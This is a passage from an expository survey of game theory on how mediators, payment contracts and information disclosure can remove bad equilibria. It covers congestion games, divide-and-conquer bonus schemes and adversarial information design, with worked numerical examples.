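Games in which everyone chooses among the same parallel links can be just as bad if costs rise sharply with crowding. Suppose ten users choose between two servers, and a server fails only if all ten use it, which costs each of them 1. In the worst Nash equilibrium, each user picks a server at random, and a failure occurs with probability 1/512. A mediator could instead send all ten to one server with probability 1/21, and otherwise send one random user to one server and the other nine to the other. A user who obeys faces a failure with probability 1/21. Switching raises this to 2/21, because a user who was sent alone would join the other nine. Everyone therefore strictly prefers to obey, and failures are about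 24 times as likely as in the worst Nash equilibrium.

With linear costs on parallel links, by contrast, the price of mediation is exactly 1. A user's expected cost on a link depends only on the average number of other users there. These averages add up to the same number however the mediator arranges her lottery, so some link always has a low enough expected cost to protect the user. With concave costs, which level off as crowding increases, the price of mediation is at most 4.

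The earlier smoothness bounds also apply to correlated equilibria, so in congestion games with affine costs no mediator can raise the total cost above 5/2 times the optimum. She can still make the outcome much worse in an individual game whose Nash equilibria are all better than that bound.

### When players have private information

A mediator often doesn't know what the players can do or want. Fujii studies valid utility games, like the earlier game with two towns, but gives each player a private type that determines her available actions. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. The benchmark is the average total a planner could achieve if he knew all the types and controlled every player.

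The mediator can communicate with the players in several ways:

- She collects no reports and privately sends each player a complete plan, such as "if you can reach X, go there, and otherwise go to Y".
- She asks the players for their types but can't check the answers, then privately recommends an action to each. In equilibrium, no player can gain by lying, by disobeying or by doing both. Game theorists call this a communication equilibrium.
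- She knows the types or can verify the reports, so the players only need to have no reason to disobey. The name for this is a Bayesian solution.

The table gives the worst and best equilibria as shares of the benchmark. "Order 1/√n" means that the guaranteed share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of players, n, grows.

| Protocol | Worst, independent types | Best, independent types | Worst, correlated types | Best, correlated types |
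|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator, or plans without reports | 1/2 | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63 | order 1/√n | order 1/√n |
| Reports she can't verify | 1/2 | between 0.63 and 0.80 | order 1/√n | at least order 1/√n, at most 0.80 |
| Types she knows | between 0.316 and 0.441 | 1 | order 1/√n | 1 |

The figures for the worst equilibrium apply to all valid utility games, but those for the best equilibrium apply only to basic utility games, in which each player earns exactly what her presence adds to the total.

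### Why knowing the types can lower the worst case

One of Fujii's examples has n players and n places, each worth 1 if anyone serves it. Half of the players are free to serve any place. Each of the others can serve only one place, chosen at random, and earns nothing if a free player also serves it. When n is large, these fixed players cover about 39 per cent of the places on their own. The free players could raise that to 89 per cent by filling empty places.

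A mediator who knows where the fixed players are can instead pair each free player with a fixed one and send her to the same place. The other players seem randomly scattered to her, so she expects the same crowding wherever she goes and has no reason to disobey. Coverage stays at 39 per cent of the places, which is 44 per cent of the optimum. The free player is exactly indifferent between obeying and going elsewhere, and she is even easier to keep there if she tolerates small missed gains.

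This scheme fails if the mediator has to rely on players' reports. A fixed player could name the wrong place, which would send his free partner elsewhere and might let the fixed player earn something.

Players' ability to lie also explains why communication equilibria with independent types guarantee at least half the benchmark. A player can report a random type, drawn from the known distribution, so that the advice to the others doesn't depend on her real one. She can then deviate as the bidders do in Syrgkanis and Tardos's proof, by drawing imaginary types for the others and acting as though they were real. In equilibrium she can't gain this way, and the guarantee follows from the usual smoothness argument. With a tolerance of ε, the guaranteed total falls by nε/2. If the mediator can verify types, players can't lie, so the proof no longer works.

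Fujii proves a weaker guarantee for a mediator who knows the types. Every equilibrium achieves at least half the total that the players could achieve with the best set of plans in which each player's plan depends only on that player's type. When types are independent, the best such plans achieve at least 1 − 1/e of the benchmark, so every equilibrium achieves at least half of that, or about 0.316 of the benchmark. The exact worst case is still unknown.

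### Knowing what is best and acting on it

The shortfall of those plans, which Fujii calls the strategy representability gap, would remain even if every player wanted to maximise the total. Suppose there are n volunteers and n tasks, and each volunteer can do only about 2 log n of the tasks, picked at random. A planner who knows everyone's abilities can almost always match volunteers to tasks so that all n get done. Volunteers who know only their own abilities sometimes choose the same task, which leaves about 1/e of the tasks undone.

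With correlated types, the gap can be much larger. In another example, each of n players has √n numbered options, and on any given day one number is right. If everyone chooses it, they cover n different places, but all the players who choose the same wrong number end up in the same place. No player can tell from her own type which number is right, so even the best plans cover at most 2√n places on average. With 100 players, that is at most 20 places instead of 100.

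In basic utility games, a mediator who knows the players' types can achieve the optimum. The optimum is always an equilibrium in these games, as it is under the marginal-contribution rule, so the players obey if she recommends the optimal actions for their actual types.

If the mediator has to ask players for their types, she may know what to do with honest answers but be unable to get them. Suppose three places are worth 2, 1 and almost nothing. Player 1's type alone determines whether he serves the place worth 2 or the nearly worthless one, and the two types are equally likely. Player 2 can serve either the place worth 1 or both of the others.

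In the optimum, player 2 goes wherever player 1 is not, and the total averages about 2.5. But player 1 earns something only if player 2 goes to the place worth 1, so he will always report whatever makes this more likely. The mediator must therefore give the same advice whatever player 1 reports. Without useful information, player 2 does best to serve the two places together, and the total is only about 2, or 80 per cent of the optimum.

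### Which protocol should a designer choose?

A mediator who can verify types can reach every equilibrium that she could reach with unverified reports, and usually others. Someone who judges a mechanism by its best equilibrium should therefore always want verification, but someone who judges it by its worst may not, because across all valid utility games with independent types, verification lowers the guaranteed share of the optimal welfare from 1/2 to 0.441 or less.

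Verification may only help in one game and only hurt in another. In the game with three places, it raises the best total from about 2 to 2.5. The worst stays at about 2, because player 2 can always secure what she earns by serving the two places together. In the game with free and fixed players, the mediator can reach the optimum with unverified reports, since the fixed players want her to know where they are and to keep the free players away. Verification therefore cannot improve the best case, and it lowers the worst from at least 50 per cent of the optimum to 44 per cent or less. That game is not a basic utility game, and Fujii leaves open whether verification can lower the worst case below half the optimum in basic utility games, which are a narrower class.

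These worst cases allow for any mediator who uses the protocol, including a malicious one, so they are the right figures for a designer who sets up a channel that someone else will run. A designer who writes the messages herself can avoid the most harmful ones, but Aumann's game shows that she can't be sure the players will read her messages as she intends.

A mediator who knows nothing the players don't can never improve the worst equilibrium through advice alone. The players can all ignore her and play any equilibrium of the original game, so judged by the worst equilibrium, she can at best match a mediator who stays silent. To do better, she has to change the payoffs or tell the players something they don't know.

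## What does it cost to remove bad equilibria with payments?

Payments can remove a bad equilibrium that advice leaves in place. In the A/B game, the mediator's promise cost her nothing, because she could see the players' actions and owed money only if they failed to match. An employer often sees only whether a project has succeeded, so if she promises a bonus for success, she has to pay it when the project succeeds.

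Contract theorists call such a designer a principal and the players her agents. Suppose two agents can each work, at a cost of 1, or shirk. Their project succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 1/2 if one works and 1/4 if neither does. Success is worth 20 to the principal, out of which she promises to pay each agent a bonus. This example follows Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004). If each bonus is 2, the agents' expected payoffs are as follows.

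| | Work | Shirk |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Shirk** | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Both agents working is an equilibrium, since an agent who shirked alone would still get 1. It leaves the principal 20 − 4 = 16. Both shirking is also an equilibrium, but it leaves her only 16/4 = 4.

An agent with a bonus of b gains b/2 − 1 by working if the other works, and b/4 − 1 if the other shirks. To rule out joint shirking, the principal must give one agent a bonus above 4, so that he works even if the other shirks. The other agent, knowing this, will work for a bonus just above 2. Bonuses of 4.01 and 2.01 leave joint work as the only equilibrium, and the principal gets 13.98.

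With payments of exactly 4 and 2, the first agent is indifferent between working and shirking if the other shirks. Joint shirking is therefore still an equilibrium, worth 3.5 to the principal. She can secure any amount below 14 but not 14, which is another supremum that no mechanism attains. No other payment scheme does better. Paying only one agent secures just under 8, and paying nobody secures 5.

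Planning for the worst equilibrium thus costs the principal 2 of the hoped-for 16. That 2 goes to the agent with the larger bonus, and joint work produces a surplus of 18 under either contract.

### The margin against small mistakes

Suppose the agents may overlook gains of up to ε. The first agent must now gain more than ε by working alone, so his bonus has to exceed 4 + 4ε, and the second agent's has to exceed 2 + 2ε. The bonuses rise by more than ε because one agent's effort changes the chance of success by only a quarter or a half. If the agents use pure strategies and ε is small, the principal can therefore secure almost 14 − 6ε.

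Ruling out bad equilibria takes larger bonuses when the agents can randomise. At ε = 0.01, bonuses just above 4.04 and 2.02 rule out every bad pure ε-equilibrium. But if the second agent shirks and the first works with a tiny probability, the first agent's average missed gain is at most 0.01, so this is still an ε-equilibrium, and it leaves the principal about 3.5. Bonuses of 4.4 and 2.4 would guarantee her about 12.8 whether or not the agents randomise. As ε falls to 0, the most she can guarantee herself approaches 14 in both cases.

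### Why pay identical agents differently?

The two agents are identical, but the first gets twice the bonus of the second. The second agent needs less because he knows about the first agent's bonus. If both bonuses were public and equal, both would have to be above 4, because at least one must be, and the principal would be left with less than 12.

In Winter's general model, a project needs n tasks and each agent performs one. Every optimal contract pays one agent just enough to make working worthwhile when nobody else works, another just enough when only the first works, and so on. With three agents, an effort cost of 1 and a success probability that halves with each shirker, the bonuses are 8, 4 and 2. In an example from Winter's 2024 lecture slides on *Incentives and Discrimination*, the agents' costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The optimal bonuses are still about 8, 4 and 2, but the agent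 with the lowest cost must get the 8. An outsider who saw only the pay would probably infer a large difference in ability.

These gaps arise because each agent's work adds more when others work too. Winter proves that every optimal contract pays all the agents different amounts exactly when the technology has this property. Suppose instead that the project succeeded with probability 3/4 when one agent worked. Working would then add 1/2 to the chance of success if the other agent shirked, but only 1/4 if he worked. The principal would need bonuses of 4 each to make joint work an equilibrium at all, and anything above that would make it the only one. Removing the bad equilibria would cost almost nothing. (Agents who do differ can also end up with equal bonuses. Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023), in *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*, identify the conditions under which that is optimal.)

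The bad equilibrium also depends on the agents' inability to act together. With bonuses just above 2, each earns about 1 if both work and about 1/2 if both shirk, so both would gain if they switched from shirking to working at the same time. Winter shows that if an equilibrium must also survive joint deviations by groups of agents, equal bonuses at the lower level are enough. A principal whose agents can talk and trust one another may therefore be paying extra to rule out an equilibrium they would avoid on their own.

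### Divide and conquer

Economists call this a divide-and-conquer contract. The principal ranks the agents and makes each an offer that he will accept as long as those before him have accepted theirs. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, asks what a principal who trades with several agents loses if she can't steer them to her preferred equilibrium, or can't offer them different terms, when each trade affects the other agents. In this setting the principal sees each agent's action, so she can pay or charge him for it directly.

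Two firms are deciding whether to join a platform. Membership is worth 3 to a firm if the other joins and 1 if it doesn't. If the platform's owner could pick the equilibrium, she would charge each firm 3 and collect 6. But at those prices, it is also an equilibrium for neither firm to join. To rule that out, she charges one firm slightly less than 1, so that it joins whatever the other does, and charges the other slightly less than 3, which it will pay because it knows the first will join. She collects almost 4. According to *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025), Segal proved that when agents' actions reinforce one another, any contracts that make the principal's target the only equilibrium must work through a chain of this kind.

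Chan asks whether such contracts make sense for a principal who is not completely pessimistic. Many of these games have a potential function, as congestion games do, but here it rises when an agent gains by switching alone. A common prediction is that agents settle on the outcome with the highest potential. In the platform game, the potential is 4 minus the two prices if both firms join, and 0 if neither does. A principal who trusts this prediction can therefore charge at most 4 in total, the same as a principal who plans for the worst equilibrium.

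Chan proves that divide-and-conquer contracts are optimal for every belief at least as pessimistic as this prediction, under some conditions on how the agents affect one another. The principal has to rank the agents by the weights in the title, from lowest to highest. An agent's weight measures how much their payoff changes when the potential changes by one unit.

It matters here whether the principal pays for actions or for success. With success bonuses, the potential of the two-agent game is the success probability minus 1/b for each agent who works, where b is his bonus. When each bonus is 8/3, the potential is the same whether both agents work or both shirk. A principal who trusted agents to play the equilibrium with the highest potential would pay about 5.33 in total, while one who planned for the worst equilibrium would pay 6.

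### Private offers and visible effort

Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, show that the principal can protect herself against the worst equilibrium for about 5.33 too, if she makes her offers privately. She draws a number k at random from 1 to m, then tosses a coin to decide which agent gets k and which gets k + 1. Each agent learns only his own number and bonus. The bonus is just above 4 for number 1, just above 2 for number m + 1, and just above 8/3 for every number in between.

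An agent with number 1 works whatever he expects the other to do. An agent with number 2 thinks the other is equally likely to have number 1 or number 3. Even if an agent with number 3 would shirk, working raises the chance of success by 3/8 on average (1/2 if the other works and 1/4 if he shirks), so a bonus above 8/3 is enough. An agent with number 3 then knows that an agent with number 2 will work, and the same reasoning continues up to number m + 1. The expected total of the two bonuses is 16/3 + 2/(3m). When m is large, almost every agent gets about 8/3, and the principal secures nearly 14.67.

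Equal pay is now cheaper than unequal pay. An agent who is sure his colleague will work needs only a small bonus, but one who is sure his colleague will shirk needs a very large one, so keeping both unsure lowers the total. The saving grows quickly with the size of the team. The table gives the total bonuses for teams in which each agent's cost of effort is 1 and each shirker halves the probability of success.

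| Agents | To make joint work an equilibrium | To make it the only one, public offers | To make it the only one, private offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 10.29 |
| 5 | 10 | 62 | 25.81 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 | 100.10 |

Suppose ten agents work on a project worth 200. A principal who assumes the best equilibrium pays 20 and expects to keep 180. To rule out the equilibrium in which all the agents shirk, she would have to promise one of them more than 1,024 if her offers are public. That is more than the project is worth, so the most she can guarantee herself is about 0.2, by paying nobody. With private offers, she can guarantee herself nearly 100.

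Private offers work only if the principal can commit to her lottery and keep the results secret. Halac and colleagues show that secrecy gains her nothing if agents can prove to one another what their contracts say. Without commitment, she would be tempted to cut the first agent's bonus from 4 to 2 when the second agent can't see it, and hope that both still work. The second agent has reason to suspect this. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers cannot arise in equilibrium if offers are private and an agent who receives a surprising offer doesn't change his beliefs about the others' offers.

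Letting agents see one another's effort can be cheaper still. Suppose the second agent chooses after seeing whether the first has worked. A bonus just above 2 makes him work if the first agent did and shirk if not. The first agent's choice therefore moves the chance of success from 1/4 to 1, and a bonus of 4/3 is enough to make him work. If the second agent always responds in his own interest, the principal pays about 3.33 and secures almost 16.67, compared with at most 16 when the agents chose at the same time.

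### Full implementation

In economists' terms, the contract with bonuses of 4.01 and 2.01 implements joint work. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999) gives the general definition. A social choice rule lists the desired outcomes for every combination of preferences people might have. A mechanism implements the rule if, for every such combination, each desired outcome is a Nash equilibrium outcome and no Nash equilibrium gives anything else. Economists now call this full implementation, to distinguish it from merely having one good equilibrium.

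Maskin proves that with three or more people, two conditions on the rule are enough. Monotonicity requires a desired outcome to stay desired when preferences change, as long as it doesn't fall relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. No veto power requires an outcome to be desired if everyone except possibly one person ranks it first.

Some mechanisms remove bad equilibria by sending players into a side game that has no equilibrium, such as a contest to name the highest integer. This resembles the earlier problem with worst-case scores, where a mechanism without an exact equilibrium looked better than any other. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, avoid such side games by allowing lotteries and payments. They show that a finite mechanism can then implement a rule in both pure and mixed equilibria exactly when the rule is monotonic.

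Full implementation is a pass-or-fail criterion, while worst-equilibrium value is a matter of degree, and the two can lead to different contracts. Suppose success in the two-agent project were worth 7 instead of 20. Joint work would still give the largest surplus, 5, but implementing it would leave the principal just under 1. If she paid nothing, both agents would shirk and she would get 1.75. A principal who maximises her worst-equilibrium value would therefore pay nothing and let both agents shirk.

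A contract can also pass the test and still be fragile, as the bonuses of 4.01 and 2.01 are if agents overlook small gains.

### When agents are substitutes

The ten-agent project shows that protection can be prohibitively expensive when agents are complementary. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can't happen when the agents' actions are substitutes.

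In their model, each agent i chooses a set of actions Sᵢ, which may be empty, and each action has a cost. If S is the set of all actions taken, the project yields a reward f(S). The contract pays agent i a share αᵢ of the reward, so he earns αᵢf(S) − c(Sᵢ), where c(Sᵢ) is the total cost of his actions. The principal keeps (1 − Σᵢαᵢ)f(S). A bonus of 2 for a success worth 20 is a share of 10 per cent. The reward is submodular if taking more actions never increases the amount that another action would add to it.

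The robustness theorem applies to a contract with a pure Nash equilibrium S*. If the reward is submodular, the principal can change the contract so that every coarse correlated equilibrium of the new contract is worth at least a constant fraction of what S* was worth to her. The fraction doesn't depend on the number of agents or actions.

The proof relies mostly on a lemma about multiplying every share by some γ > 1. Let S be the random set of actions in any coarse correlated equilibrium of the new contract.

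1. Agent i doesn't gain by committing to Sᵢ*, his part of the old equilibrium. Dividing this condition by his new share, γαᵢ, expresses it in units of reward.
2. Add up these conditions over the agents. Because f is submodular, the amounts that the agents' current actions add to the reward sum to at most f(S). The amounts that their old actions would add sum to at least f(S*) − f(S).
3. Under the old contract nobody wanted to drop out, so the cost of Sᵢ* was at most αᵢ times what it added. After division by γαᵢ, these costs sum to at most f(S*)/γ.

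Together the steps give E[f(S)] ≥ f(S*) − E[f(S)] − f(S*)/γ, and therefore

E[f(S)] ≥ ½(1 − 1/γ)·f(S*).

This is close to a smoothness proof, with the old equilibrium in place of the optimum. The division in step 1 is new, and is needed because the principal's payoff is not the sum of the agents' payoffs. Because of this division, if agents may miss gains of up to ε, the guaranteed reward falls by half the sum of ε/(γαᵢ), so agents with very small shares weaken the guarantee most. For someone with a 1 per cent share, a missed gain of 0.01 corresponds to a whole unit of reward.

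With γ = 2, every equilibrium yields at least a quarter of the old reward. But if the shares already added up to a half, doubling them would leave the principal with nothing. The transformation therefore stops paying some agents before it raises the shares of the others. This doesn't weaken the incentives of those who remain, because their actions add at least as much to the reward when others do less.

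| Situation in the old equilibrium | New contract | Fraction of the principal's old payoff secured |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that cost nothing yield at least 2/17 of her old payoff by themselves | A share of 1/(2n) for each of the n agents | 1/68 |
| One agent has a share above 3/4 and dominates production | Pay only him, and raise his share halfway to 1 | 2/17 |
| One agent has a share above 3/4 but does not dominate | Pay him nothing and double the other shares | 1/40 |
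| No share is above 3/4 | Split the agents into two groups with at most 3/4 each, keep the group that yields more alone, and raise its shares by a sixth | 1/224 |

The first row that applies decides the contract. An agent "dominates" if the reward from his actions alone, multiplied by 1 minus his share, is at least four times the reward from everyone else's actions. In the last row, γ is 7/6, so the lemma secures 1/14 of the better group's reward. That group yields at least half of f(S*), and the principal keeps at least 1/8 of whatever it yields, which makes 1/224. (The lemma also adds a tiny amount to every share, to give agents a reason to take actions that cost them nothing.)

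In simple cases, the principal can do much better than these constants guarantee. Suppose each of two agents can work at a cost of 1, and the reward is 180 if one works and 200 if both do. If each agent gets 5 per cent of the reward, both working is an equilibrium worth 180 to the principal, but so is one working alone, which is worth 162. The last row of the table applies, with both agents in one group, and their shares rise to 5.83 per cent. Working is then strictly better for each agent whatever the other does, so the principal secures about 176.7. The theorem's constant guarantees her only 180/224, or about 0.8.

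### A stronger benchmark

A mixed equilibrium can be worth more to the principal than any pure one. In the same example, giving each agent a share of 1/36 creates a mixed equilibrium in which each works with probability 0.9, worth 183.6 to her. No contract has a pure equilibrium worth more than 180. But under this contract, one agent working alone is again an equilibrium, worth 170, so its best case is better and its worst case is worse than those of the contract that secures 176.7.

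Dütting and colleagues' lifting theorem limits how much she can gain this way. For any contract and any of its coarse correlated equilibria, some contract has a pure equilibrium worth at least 1/112 as much to her. To find that contract and equilibrium, they scale up the shares of a suitable group of agents and take the set of actions with the highest potential, f(S) − Σᵢc(Sᵢ)/αᵢ. When one agent dominates, they pay only him.

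Together, the two theorems imply that for submodular rewards, some contract's worst coarse correlated equilibrium is worth at least 1/(112 × 224), or about 1/25,000, of the best one under any contract. This bound is useless as a forecast, but it rules out a loss that grows with the size of the team, which does occur with complements. Dütting and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a contract with a constant-factor guarantee of this kind.

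Other work on submodular rewards gives guarantees for simpler payment rules. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within a constant factor of the best contract paying everyone the same share. If no agent produces too much alone, the guarantee covers every equilibrium. In *Compensation Design* (2026), the principal has a budget B and sees who takes part. She pays each participant B times the fraction of the total value that would be lost without that participant, so the payments never exceed the budget. If nobody's cost is more than λB, with λ below 1, every coarse correlated equilibrium achieves at least 1/(2 + 1/(1 − λ)) of the optimal value. This bound is a quarter when λ is 1/2 and close to a third when every cost is small.

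### Other kinds of reward

The lifting theorem also covers the wider class of XOS rewards, which are the maximum of several additive functions, like the bidders' valuations in the simultaneous auctions. The robustness theorem does not extend to them. For any fixed factor, there are XOS rewards for which every contract has a pure equilibrium that is worse, by more than that factor, than the best equilibrium achievable under any contract.

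Subadditive rewards, a still wider class, require only that two sets of actions together never yield more than the sum of what each yields alone. Even the lifting theorem fails for this class. Dütting and colleagues construct a project with 2n agents whose work has a cost, plus two agents who can take part for free. When all 2n work and the free agents' choices are fixed, half of the 2n each add 1 to the reward and half each add 2, so the shares needed to keep them all working add up to the whole reward. If the two free agents each choose by tossing a coin, each of the 2n adds 1.5 on average, and the shares add up to only 8/9 of the reward. The principal's payoff in this mixed equilibrium grows like √n, while no pure equilibrium gives her more than 6.5. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, prove that the gap between the best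 coarse correlated equilibrium and the best pure one never grows faster than √n.

For supermodular rewards, where actions are complements, the principal gets no more from the best correlated equilibrium than from the best pure one. She can get more from a coarse correlated equilibrium when agents have several actions. In one example it gives her about 0.16, while no pure equilibrium under any contract gives her anything. For rewards that are neither subadditive nor supermodular, even independent randomisation can give her a positive payoff when pure equilibria give her nothing, and this can happen with only four agents.

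These comparisons for complements all concern the best equilibrium, but the main danger is the worst one. In the ten-agent project, the best pure equilibrium was worth 180, while public bonuses could guarantee only 0.2. The ratio between the two grows without limit as the team and the value of success grow.

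## What can a designer guarantee by controlling information?

A designer who cannot pay the players may still have information they want. A bank regulator, for example, may know which banks are sound. The designer can remove bad equilibria by deciding who learns what, without changing any payoffs.

In what economists call information design, the designer commits to a rule for sending messages before she learns the facts. The players know the rule, and each uses it to interpret his own message. In the adversarial version, the designer judges each rule by its worst equilibrium.

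### How private messages can leave only one equilibrium

*Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2020) adapts an example from Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020). Two players each decide whether to invest. The state of the world is good or bad with equal probability. Staying out earns nothing, and investing earns the following.

| | Bad state, alone | Bad state, together | Good state, alone | Good state, together |
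|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | −7 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Player 2** | −8 | −5 | 1 | 4 |

The designer wants as many investors as possible on average. If she says nothing, nobody invests, because player 2 would lose 0.5 on average even if player 1 joined him, and player 1 would lose 2.5 without player 2. If she reveals the state, both invest when it is good and neither does when it is bad, so she gets one investor on average.

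An optimistic designer would tell player 1 to invest in every case, and player 2 to invest whenever the state is good and in four-fifths of the bad cases. When player 2 hears "invest", the state is good with probability 5/9, so he expects to break even and is willing to obey. If both obey, an average of 1.9 players invest. But under the same messages, it is also an equilibrium for both to stay out, since player 1 would lose 2.5 by investing alone and player 2 would lose 3. The rule's worst equilibrium therefore has no investors, which is fewer than revealing the state would guarantee.

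A public message can do better. Suppose the designer announces "go" whenever the state is good and in some of the bad cases. To rule out an equilibrium in which both players stay out, player 1 must be willing to invest after hearing "go" even if he expects to be alone. This requires the probability of a good state, given "go", to be above 7/9. Player 2 will then follow. The designer can therefore say "go" in just under 2/7 of the bad cases, which guarantees almost 9/7, or about 1.29, investors on average.

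With private messages she can say "go" in almost half of the bad cases. The state is then good with probability just above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, investing alone would cost player 1 an average of 1 and player 2 an average of 2, while investing together would earn them 2 and 1. A public "go" would therefore leave both staying out as an equilibrium. So she gives each player a private number instead:

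1. She draws an order, which puts player 1 first two times out of three.
2. She draws a whole number m, starting from 0, from a distribution so flat that neighbouring numbers are almost equally likely.
3. She gives m + 1 to the player who is first in the order and m + 2 to the other.
4. In a small fraction of the good cases, she skips these steps and gives both players the number 1. This fraction is small, but much larger than the chance of drawing any particular m.

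In the remaining bad cases, she tells both players that the state is bad.

A player with number 1 is almost sure that the state is good, so he invests whatever he expects the other to do. A player with number 2 knows that the other has either 1, and will invest, or 3, and at worst will stay out. When player 1 has number 2, he thinks he is first in the order, with the other holding 3, with probability 2/3. If the chance of a good state were exactly 2/3, his expected payoff from investing would be 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0. Player 2's expected payoff with number 2 would be 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0. The true chance of a good state is slightly above 2/3, which makes both payoffs positive, so a player with number 2 invests. A player with number 3 can rely on that and invests too, and the same reasoning covers every higher number.

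| What the players learn | Investors in the worst equilibrium | Investors in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The state | 1 | 1 |
| The best public message for the worst case | almost 1.29 | almost 1.29 |
| Private numbers | almost 1.5 | almost 1.5 |
| The optimist's recommendations | 0 | 1.9 |

The chain of reasoning starts from a rare message, so small mistakes can break it. If nobody invests, only players with number 1 miss a gain. Suppose the designer gives both players that number in one case out of 200. Player 1 then misses at most 2 × 1/200 = 0.01 on average, and player 2 even less, so nobody investing is an ε-equilibrium at ε = 0.01. For any fixed rule, the worst case recovers as ε falls to 0, so V₀ = 1.5. At a given ε, though, the designer must send each message often enough that responding to it wrongly would lose a player more than ε on average.

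### Sequential obedience

Morris and colleagues generalise this to any finite number of players who each choose between a low and a high action. They assume that the high action never becomes less attractive to a player when others take it, and that in at least one state it is best for every player whatever the others do. Such a game always has a smallest equilibrium, in which the fewest players take the high action, and this is the worst equilibrium for a designer who wants them to take it.

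An optimistic designer only has to make sure that players want to obey if they expect everyone else to obey. The pessimist needs a stronger condition, sequential obedience. Imagine that everyone starts at the low action and the designer calls players one at a time, in a random order that may depend on the state and may leave some players out. A player does not know his place in the order. He must still strictly gain, on average, by switching when she calls him, even if only the players ahead of him switch. In symbols, for every player i whom she ever calls,

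Σ ν(γ, θ)·dᵢ(γ, θ) > 0,

where the sum runs over the states θ and the orders γ that include player i. Here ν(γ, θ) is the probability of that order and state, and dᵢ(γ, θ) is what player i gains from the high action in state θ when only the players ahead of him in γ take it. The players really move at the same time, and the order is only a way of checking their incentives.

Morris and colleagues prove that every outcome the designer can secure satisfies both ordinary and sequential obedience. For any rule for sending messages, their proof starts with everyone at the low action and lets players take turns switching whenever their messages make switching strictly better. This process leads to the smallest equilibrium, and the proof records the order in which players switch. Each switch is profitable given the earlier ones, so a player also gains on average across all the cases in which he switches.

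The converse also requires that everyone take the high action with positive probability in the state where that action is always best. The designer can then turn the order into private numbers, as in the example.

The condition also implies that no rule can secure 1.5 investors or more. If both players switch, their gains add up to 6 in the good state (2 + 4 or 1 + 5) and to −12 in the bad state (−7 − 5 or −8 − 4), whichever switches first. Each player's average gain must be positive, so the sum of the two averages must be too. The good state contributes at most 6 × 1/2 = 3 to that sum, so the probability that the state is bad and both invest must be below 3/12 = 1/4. Having only one player invest in the bad state would reduce the sum by 7 or 8 per investor instead of 6.

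Since all the conditions are linear, a linear program can find the best outcome that the designer can secure or approach. But the program has a variable for each combination of state and order, and the number of orders, counting those that leave players out, grows from 16 with three players to almost ten million with ten.

The designer's problem is simpler if the game has a potential function and both the potential and her objective are convex, which roughly means that the players are not too different and that she does not prefer partial participation. It is then optimal for either everyone or no one to take the high action. The optimist's rule in the example treats the players differently because player 1 is easier to persuade. The pessimist's rule treats them differently only in the hidden order, where player 1 goes first more often because he loses less by investing alone. The random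 ranks that let Halac and colleagues' principal pay smaller bonuses work in the same way, by keeping agents unsure of their place in the chain.

### What if every message is public?

A regulator who publishes stress test results cannot send each investor a private number, but she can use the private information that investors often already have. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) studies a large crowd of investors deciding whether to fund a bank. A bank of strength θ survives if the share of investors who fund it is more than 1 − θ. If θ is 0 or less, the bank fails whatever investors do, and if θ is above 1, it survives whatever they do.

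An optimistic regulator would announce only whether θ is above 0, since everyone could then fund the banks that pass, and every bank that can survive would. In one of the paper's examples, however, some of these banks fail in the worst equilibrium. The strength θ is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 2. Funding a bank earns 1 − c if it survives and loses c if it fails, where c is slightly above 1/2, say 0.52. A bank that passes is equally likely to have θ below or above 1, so an investor who expects nobody else to fund it thinks it will survive with probability 1/2. Since c is above 1/2, he expects to lose by funding it. It is therefore an equilibrium for everyone to stay away, and banks with θ between 0 and 1 then fail.

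The regulator can save all of them with a more detailed announcement, which also says whether a bank that passes is "intermediate", with θ between 5/6 and 7/6, or "extreme". Each investor has seen one of two private signals, H or L, and how common each signal is varies irregularly with θ.

- If it is extreme, investors with signal H think that θ is above 1 with probability 8/15, or about 0.533, so they fund the bank whatever the others do. They are numerous enough to save any bank stronger than 1/3. Investors with signal L therefore think that it will survive with probability at least 11/15, and they fund it too.
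- If it is intermediate, the investors with signal L are the more optimistic ones. They think that θ is above 1 with probability 2/3, so they fund it. They make up at least a third of the crowd and the bank needs no more than a sixth, so the others follow.

The extra detail helps because it changes which investors are more optimistic. Inostroza and Pavan prove that a pass-or-fail result is enough if public news can never reverse that ranking.

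They also prove that the regulator loses nothing by getting all investors to act alike. Starting from any disclosure policy, she can add an announcement of whether the bank would survive the worst play under that policy. If she announces that it would, investors can rule out the states in which funding it would have lost them money, which makes them more willing to fund it at every step of their reasoning. But they must stay unsure why the others are funding it. Some do so because they think the bank is strong enough to survive alone, and others because they count on the first group.

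A simple pass mark may not be the best policy. Suppose c is 1/2 and each investor's private estimate of θ is off by at most 0.1, with all errors in that range equally likely. With no announcement, banks weaker than 0.5 fail. The best pass mark is 0.4. The investor who is hardest to persuade has an estimate of 0.5, so he already knows that θ is at least 0.4, and passing some weaker banks as well makes no difference to him. The regulator can therefore pass a band of banks somewhat below 0.4 and fail a narrower band just above it, which reduces the total number of failures. A pass mark is optimal if the benefit of saving a bank rises fast enough with its strength and investors' private estimates are imprecise enough.

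### When the designer has to ask

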